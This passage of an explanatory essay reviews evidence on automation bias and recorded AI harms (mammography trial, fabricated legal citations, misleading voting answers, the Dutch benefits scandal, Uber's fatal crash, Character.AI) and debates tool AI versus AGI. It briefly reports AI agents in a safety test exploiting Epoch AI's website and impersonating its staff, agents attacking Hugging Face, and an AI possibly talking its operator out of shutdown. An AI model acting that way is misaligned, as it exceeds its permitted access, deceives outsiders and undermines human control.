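The strongest evidence that people can use imperfect AI safely comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read in this way or with the help of AI. The AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, and it also marked suspicious areas (The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the details). The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*; Sánchez sets them beside the earlier analyses:

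| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, from two readings per scan to about 1.1, so roughly nine scans in ten had a single human reader. If those readers had grown careless, more cancers should have been found between screenings. Slightly fewer were found, though the difference could be due to chance.

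The benefit of the higher detection rate is uncertain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden at least until then. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

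Radiologists also read the mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and did terribly when the suggestions were wrong, so the Swedish success can't be due to radiologists being especially resistant to bad advice. The Swedish tool was far more accurate than Dratsch's invented one. It also pointed to a spot on the scan, which a radiologist could examine in moments, whereas Dratsch's readers saw a finished verdict. Sánchez thinks ease of checking may explain why AI helps more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as working it out. He calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by varying one feature at a time.

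How the Swedish researchers introduced the AI also mattered. They kept a radiologist on every scan and compared the results with ordinary screening. They examined safety in the first 80,000 women and later counted the cancers that everyone had missed. Most people who start using a chatbot at work do none of this, and would have no way of knowing if their results got worse.

### What reduces over-reliance

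The advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer is more popular than the evidence justifies. In the dermatology study, doctors answered first and then changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also gave their own estimate first, but did much worse. They had to judge whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more common, but it made them larger.

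Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show how much deciding first helps. Everett's trial tested both orders, and *AI Consilium* reports that doctors improved whether they used AI for a first opinion or a second one.

Deciding first also has drawbacks. The doctor has to do the whole job before consulting the tool, which loses most of the time the tool might have saved. And once people have committed to an answer, they may be slow to drop it, which may be partly why the dermatologists kept 61 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected. When the AI is much better than its user at a task, a rule that protects the user's first opinion could do more harm than good.

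Explanations don't seem to be a good remedy. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and pictures meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not prevent the drop. Another study cited in *AI Consilium* found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors.

Specific warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true gain could be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

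The warnings take up little of doctors' time, but the hospital has to run three more models. The warnings would fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make a doctor trust it even more. Other models can probably detect errors that researchers plant in one model's advice more easily than errors all the models share, so the benefit in a real hospital may be smaller.

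### What better models would change

Several of these results, including the 35% and the 19%, are out of date as measures of what AI can do in December 2026. Bean's Oxford trial used chatbots from 2024, Goh's doctors used GPT-4, and METR's first experiment found a slowdown with tools that programmers have since replaced. A current model might ask how suddenly a headache began before recommending rest, which would remove one cause of the failures in the Oxford trial.

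The experiments with planted errors should stay relevant longer, because they measure how people respond to a wrong answer. People using a better model get fewer wrong answers, so they have less reason to check and less practice at catching mistakes. The remaining errors will probably be harder to see, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

Better models can still reduce total harm, even if people stop checking their answers. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch four-fifths of the errors, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If a newer model is wrong in 1% of cases and users catch none of the errors, that figure falls to 1%. But people give more work to a tool they trust. If they hand the new model more than twice as many decisions, or decisions in which a mistake does more than twice as much harm, it will do more harm overall than the old one.

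## What records of AI in use show

Outside of trials, people mostly learn about AI's mistakes from court rulings, accident investigations and the news. These records show that AI well short of AGI has already done serious harm, and that in several of the worst cases somebody had skipped an obvious precaution. They also show a large benefit from driverless cars. But they are a poor guide to how common harm is because, unlike in a trial, we usually don't know how many people used the AI or how often it was wrong.

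### What incident counts leave out

By mid-November 2026, the highest entry number in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, was 1828. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, up from about 17,629 two months earlier.

The monitor's total is ten times as large partly because software gathers its entries from the news, and many of them describe no harm. Entries from two days in November cover United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a Federal Reserve survey about financial risks, and a military robot maker's failure to pay its staff.

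Neither total measures how risky AI is, because nobody counts how often people use AI without trouble. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reported incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter each year if the use of AI doubled annually, but risen by a quarter if use grew by 20% a year. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also depends on how much else journalists write about AI.

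The totals also depend on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had searched for older local reports there after noticing fake videos around an election. Other additions were years old, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition.

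Each entry adds one to the total, however much harm it describes. One of the 148 concerns a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Another concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, which reportedly involved an AI targeting system. A later entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

Incident databases leave out harms that nobody notices. A patient may never learn that their doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. The databases also leave out benefits, since a crash that AI prevented is not an incident. They are useful mainly for showing that a kind of harm is real and how it came about.

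### How many people skip the check

Surveys cover ordinary use better. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it.

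The 66% includes about 24% who chose "rarely" and 42% who said they did this at least sometimes. For mistakes, the figures were 25% and 31%. Skipping the check isn't always careless, since someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym can judge the answer at a glance. But people tend to play down their bad habits, even in an anonymous survey.

Employees also reported benefits. In organisations that use AI, 58% said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said it had made them worse. These answers deserve some doubt, because the programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

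Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report complacent or inappropriate use (about 63% against 46%), and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. The trained employees were also more likely to question AI's output regularly (53% against 40%). Training may make people both better at checking the output and more willing to trust it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had also taken a course on AI, but planted errors still misled them.

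Bans look no more effective. About half of the employees had put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. The share was highest, at 67%, where employers had banned generative AI, and lowest, at 33%, where they had no policy. Many people ignore bans, but these figures don't show that bans make the problem worse, because companies with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to impose them.

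The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the survey, though the University of Melbourne team ran it independently. (The AI Incident Database has since listed an allegation that a different KPMG report contained invented citations.)

### Invented court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They filed a document citing at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had failed to check the citations and then kept defending them, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

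*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 such cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so his list leaves out fake citations that judges missed.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. People without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, but courts can still penalize them heavily for a false one. In an early case from Maine, the court threw out a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay costs.

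In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), an American federal appeals court, wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating". The number of cases Charlotin logs has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more rulings, but the fall began well before them.

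Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers were not using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

He told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". That seems right, since American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. His database shows that professionals sometimes skip a check that takes minutes, even after years of publicity about the danger, but not that they usually do.

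Other errors may be replacing the invented cases. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client could have contested, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A citation search won't catch these errors, because the cases are real. Hicks works for a non-profit that makes free checking tools, and she acknowledges that its citation search shows only whether a case exists, so someone still has to read the case.

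Specialist software does not eliminate fabrications either. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which CoCounsel, a legal assistant from the research service Westlaw, reportedly produced false quotations. In another, an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in a decision. A tribunal's mistake is worse than a lawyer's because the losing side then has to get a ruling overturned.

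### Wrong answers about voting

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

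Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

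Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. NPR reported these responses (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

A separate test in September found more problems. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have seriously misled someone. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, chose states partly because they had recently changed their rules or faced lawsuits over them, so its questions were probably harder than average. It also counted incomplete or unclear answers, which made up 16 of the 29 percentage points.

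Voting questions are hard for chatbots because deadlines and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with each election, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains. A model trained on old web pages can easily give a deadline or polling place from a past election.

Neither test counted people who lost their vote. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but many would have checked the deadline elsewhere. If 5.9% of answers were misleading and the errors fell at random, someone who asked five questions would have had about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one misleading answer. The risk was higher for users of the worst chatbots and lower for everyone else.

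Companies could avoid most of these errors by using official information. By 20 October, OpenAI had added voting information to ChatGPT from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Some of the October answers may predate this change, so the test can't show how much it helped.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

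The Dutch government pays many working parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score, based on how likely it was to contain errors or fraud. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them why a score was high (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021), so they had no good way to check it.

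A false alarm could do serious harm because the tax office treated the law as all or nothing. Parents who had failed to pay a small share of the childcare costs, or couldn't prove they had paid it, could lose the whole year's allowance and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

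More than a thousand children from these families went into care at some point. Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and found no evidence that the scandal had made this more likely. It is therefore wrong to count all of these children as victims of an algorithm, as some accounts do.

The tax office had early warnings. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report about the same group. The tax office didn't follow Palmen's advice, and the first compensation came more than two years later. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

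It is unclear how much of this the model caused. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency, which didn't require a risk score. Even with an unbiased model, families would still have faced a ruinous rule. But the model made it easier for officials to single out foreigners without having to defend the choice. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that the use of nationality was discriminatory and fined the tax office €2.75 million.

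The tax office did not take ordinary precautions. It could have tested the scores for bias, given reviewers the reasons behind them, and reclaimed only the money in dispute. The last precaution, which has nothing to do with AI, would have helped most.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

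The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her earlier movements each time |
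| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software works out that a collision is coming and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

The car first detected her from about 110 metres away, which was far enough to stop. But the software never classed her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of her path each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict that she would walk in front of the car. Engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard at false alarms, and they were relying on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

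The operator spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan, and supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

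Uber had removed two other protections. It switched off the modified Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In October 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

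That same month, Reuters reported that Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had given up on cars that needed a human to take over in an emergency. In tests in 2013, its staff had napped, put on make-up and played with their phones at up to 56 mph. The danger of relying on a bored human was therefore public knowledge five months before Herzberg died. The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had also emailed executives a few days before the crash to warn them that the company's test cars were often in accidents.

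Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She was at fault, but her job was to sit alone at night watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people are predictably bad at that. A second person in the car, or the braking system Volvo had already installed, had it been active, would probably have saved Herzberg.

### What Waymo did better, and what still went wrong

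Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is some of the strongest evidence that AI short of AGI can prevent serious harm.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and it is difficult to choose a fair group of human drivers for comparison. But the gap is so large that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't close it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three would be normal over that distance, which is too few to judge with much confidence whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Most of the miles were also on ordinary streets, because Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025.

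On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. City rides continued, at more than half a million a week. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

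The problem had been reported before. An AI Incident Database entry for April 2026 describes Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Other entries describe a Waymo car that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway.

None of this changes the 82%. The database doesn't record the injuries Waymo's cars prevented, so a person reading only the incident entries would think the cars were dangerous. But an average can also hide a rare, serious fault. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next will probably get it right, whereas cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. Shared software also means that one good repair fixes every car.

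Uber and Waymo were both testing self-driving cars, and much of the difference in their results came from how careful they were. In March 2018, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human stepping in, while Waymo's in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently. Still, Uber had a far weaker system and did less to protect the public from it.

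### Character.AI

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, some invented and some from films and television. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. He had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing that it had designed a product that made children dependent and had failed to protect them.

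Character.AI allowed American users as young as 13. When Setzer died, it had no parental controls and no automatic message pointing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The company added such a message later that year, and then a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The risk was foreseeable. Since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum watched people confide in a very simple program called ELIZA, researchers had known how easily users become attached to a machine that talks. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, partly for safety reasons, according to The Wall Street Journal. In March 2023, the month before Setzer began using Character.AI, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot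 on another app.

Whether the chatbot caused his death is harder to establish. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided the question. In the United States, about 100 of every million people aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. Any service with millions of young users will therefore have some who die by suicide, even if it has no effect on their risk. To show that chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar young people who don't use them.

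But the case for precautions doesn't depend on settling this. A company that runs the conversation can detect when a child mentions suicide, and showing a crisis message costs almost nothing. In other complaints, the harm is easier to see. In one AI Incident Database entry, Character.AI's chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content and material about self-harm.

The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its users then faced the danger that somebody might buy their conversations, which few would have thought about while confiding in a chatbot. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In December the company said that user data would go to the buyer along with the service, except for data from under-18s.

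### Faults, carelessness and misuse

Harm from AI can come from a fault in the system, careless deployment or deliberate misuse. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, 51% of reported incidents were intentional. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton's team added between May and July 2026, 64 involved scams, political influence operations or sexual images, which are mostly deliberate. These shares depend on which incidents journalists and editors notice, and a fake video of a president attracts more attention than a clerk who trusted a wrong answer.

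Developers are best placed to repair faults. Uber could rewrite software that kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo can recall its cars. Regulators can help by requiring companies to report failures and by taking a system off the road until it works, as California did.

The organisation using the AI has to fix careless deployment, and buying a better model may not be enough. A more accurate risk score would have spared some Dutch parents, but those it flagged would still have faced the same penalty, and their reviewers still wouldn't have been told the reason for the flag. Hospitals, law firms and government offices need to decide who checks the output, give that person enough time and information, and make it easy for people to challenge a decision.

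Many cases have more than one cause. Uber's software was faulty, and the company was careless in putting it on the road. In late October 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs was running AI agents in a safety test when the agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. The agents misbehaved, but the firm had also let them reach an outside organisation that had not agreed to the first of the tests. The same was true, to some extent, of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

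When someone deliberately misuses AI, it does what that person wants, so making it more reliable makes the harm worse. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are the clearest recent example. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

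Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many, and companies may also have become quicker to report them.

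Police can pursue the attackers, and AI companies can block accounts that people use for crime. Blocking accounts works less well when attackers use models that anyone can download and run privately, and the British agency found attackers using cheap open models as well as illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The remaining option is defence, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

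## A future with partial AI and no AGI

If nobody ever builds AGI, people will still have AI that finds tumours and drives taxis, and AI that helps criminals break into computers. How good that future would be depends on how many of the promised benefits of AGI partial AI can deliver and how much harm it can do.

### What tools could deliver

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants people to build plenty of AI but not AGI, at least until someone can guarantee that it is safe. He sets out the plan in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and he thinks the danger comes from having all three at once. AlphaGo played Go very well but could do nothing else, and a bot that bids in auctions acts alone but does one simple job. Systems that combine two of the properties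 are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them with care. He calls everything short of the full combination "Tool AI", which can still hurt people. He compares it to a chainsaw, and AGI to a pet tiger.

Aguirre thinks people who settled for tools might "lose surprisingly little". Much of the best scientific AI is already narrow, and medicine has plenty of talented researchers who could use better instruments. He admits cures would take longer.

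How much longer work would take without AGI depends on what slows it down. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with five spent on clinical trials, four on work that tools can do ten times faster, and one on decisions that need a person. With tools, it would take 6.4 years. An AGI that also sped up the decisions tenfold would reduce that only to 5.5, because the trials would still take five. Mathematics and software have no such trials, so the other five years of work would take about 17 months with tools and six months with AGI. Tools would have more trouble matching AGI on economic growth, because they need a limited number of people to direct them, whereas an AGI could run as millions of copies.

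These differences affect how much extinction risk is worth taking for AGI. If a successful launch raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 50, launching would be better than never launching as long as the risk was below 20%. If tools could supply five of those ten extra years without AGI, the limit would fall to 10%, and if they could supply eight, it would fall to 4%. But if AGI brought the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, tools that doubled remaining life to 80 years would lower the limit only from 97% to 94%. The case for settling for tools is therefore good if AGI would mostly give people more of what medicine already gives them, and much weaker if it would end ageing.

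Aguirre also argues for waiting because humanity can always build AGI later and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is true of humanity as a whole, but at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 40% of the people alive now would die during a 20-year wait.

### Whether tools would stay tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a related proposal in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that companies could supply machine intelligence as a collection of services instead of building one agent that pursues goals of its own. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the designs. Each would have a limited task and budget, and would stop when it finished. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system being in charge.

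Drexler's services could eventually cover nearly all intellectual work. Together they would then count as AGI by the skilled-worker standard, even if no single service did. Aguirre's plan would also let developers combine AI with ordinary software into general, highly capable systems, as long as people can follow each step. Both men propose a safer way to get many of AGI's abilities.

The usual objection is that tools are easy to turn into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people would have strong reasons to make that change, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can choose what to look up or try next. He has mostly been right. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a programmer published AutoGPT, which fed the model's answers back to it so that it could work through a long task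 alone. AutoGPT worked badly, but AI companies have since trained their models to act as agents, including the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Aguirre expects the same pressure to affect people who don't want to give up control. Keep The Future Human points to students, artists and programmers who already use AI because others do. A chief executive whose rivals let AI make faster decisions may end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". Automation bias makes this worse. The AI is still officially a tool with a human in charge, but it acts as an agent if the human approves everything.

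A tools-only future would therefore need enforcement. Aguirre wants to cap computing power and require guarantees for any system that acts on its own, with a figure for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it. One way to provide such guarantees is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. Engineers can do this today for short programs and simple properties. AI's recent success with machine-checked proofs makes formal verification more promising, but a proof covers only what someone can state precisely. It might show that a switch cuts a computer's power, but not that the AI won't talk its operator out of using it.

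### Danger without great intelligence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a 2023 essay, that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious trouble. He worried about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and growing access to the outside world. On this view, the danger depends heavily on what people connect the AI to. A chatbot that gets one answer in 50 wrong is a nuisance when used as a toy, but if it handled a million benefit claims with the same error rate, it would get 20,000 of them wrong.

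The Dutch scandal and Elaine Herzberg's death support this part of his argument, since neither involved an especially clever machine. Marcus also feared that criminals and terrorists would use AI, and that in the worst case they might help start a nuclear war or a pandemic. He said nobody knew how likely that was. AI's unreliability is partly a protection here, because a chatbot might well give a terrorist a recipe that fails. The extreme cases need AI that is good at dangerous work, but such AI could still fall short of AGI.

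AI could also do harm by falling short of expectations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a "mirage" view, on which AI is overhyped and the main risks include fraud, wasted investment and premature deployment. If progress stalled, organisations that had restructured in expectation of AGI would be left with systems that weren't good enough for the jobs they had been given.

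### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most reassuring account of such a future. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful technology that people can manage much as they managed earlier ones. They do not predict that AI will stop improving. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that their account leaves room for systems to which the head of Apple could hand over most of his decisions, and that such systems would be hard to call normal. But their account of how people adapt applies well to partial AI.

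They expect the economic effects to take decades, because a new ability has little effect until somebody builds a product around it, organisations change how they work, and regulators allow it. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that governments would have time to respond and that the harms, such as inequality, would resemble those of earlier technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that attackers don't have to wait for any of this. They propose resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Against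 engineered diseases, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

The two men admit that resilience needs many public bodies to spend money and work together, which they think the American government is bad at. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 support both their case for resilience and their warning about poor defences. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks Britain's cyber agency had seen, and many victims evidently hadn't followed it.

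*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments can give speculative risks low priority. The disagreement about speed depends partly on the kind of AI. People have to fit partial AI into their work, which takes them a long time. An AGI could do much of the fitting itself, so the decades-long spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is more believable if AGI is never built.

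### From many small harms to an irreversible one

Some researchers think that partial AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single disaster on that scale. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, smaller harms accumulate and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and homes are full of insecure devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

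The outcome in this scenario depends on whether the harms weaken people's ability to repair them. Suppose AI does four points of damage to a society's institutions each year, on a scale where 100 is total ruin, and people repair a fifth of the outstanding damage annually. The damage levels off at 20 points and returns there after any shock.

Now suppose that damage also weakens the repairers, so that the share they can fix falls steadily from a fifth, when institutions are intact, to nothing at 100. If *D* is the damage so far, yearly repairs are

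0.2 × *D* × (1 − *D*/100)

This can never exceed five points a year. The society now has a breaking point, and more damage each year brings it closer:

| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11 | more than 77 points |
| 4 points | 28 | more than 45 points |
| 4.8 points | 40 | more than 20 points |
| Over 5 points | never settles | none needed |

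Nobody has measured these quantities for a real society. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work and calls for computer simulations, so her hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

The evidence on repair is more encouraging than Kasirzadeh's scenario. She cites Covid-19 to show how quickly a local problem can become a global one, but most economies and supply chains also recovered within a few years. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the Dutch scandal and the government resigned, though repairing the damage was slow and incomplete. She is right that past civilisations were never as tightly connected as ours, which makes their recoveries less reassuring, but these connections also let help and warnings travel faster. Her argument is strongest for damage to courts, elections and a free press, because people need those to notice and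 correct other harms.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People organise, strike and change their minds, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into disaster without resisting. But he thinks the conflict itself could be among the worst disruptions, and could begin before advanced AI arrives.

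He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI did those jobs better and more cheaply, that reason would disappear, and anyone who kept relying on humans would lose to competitors who didn't. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less answerable to them.

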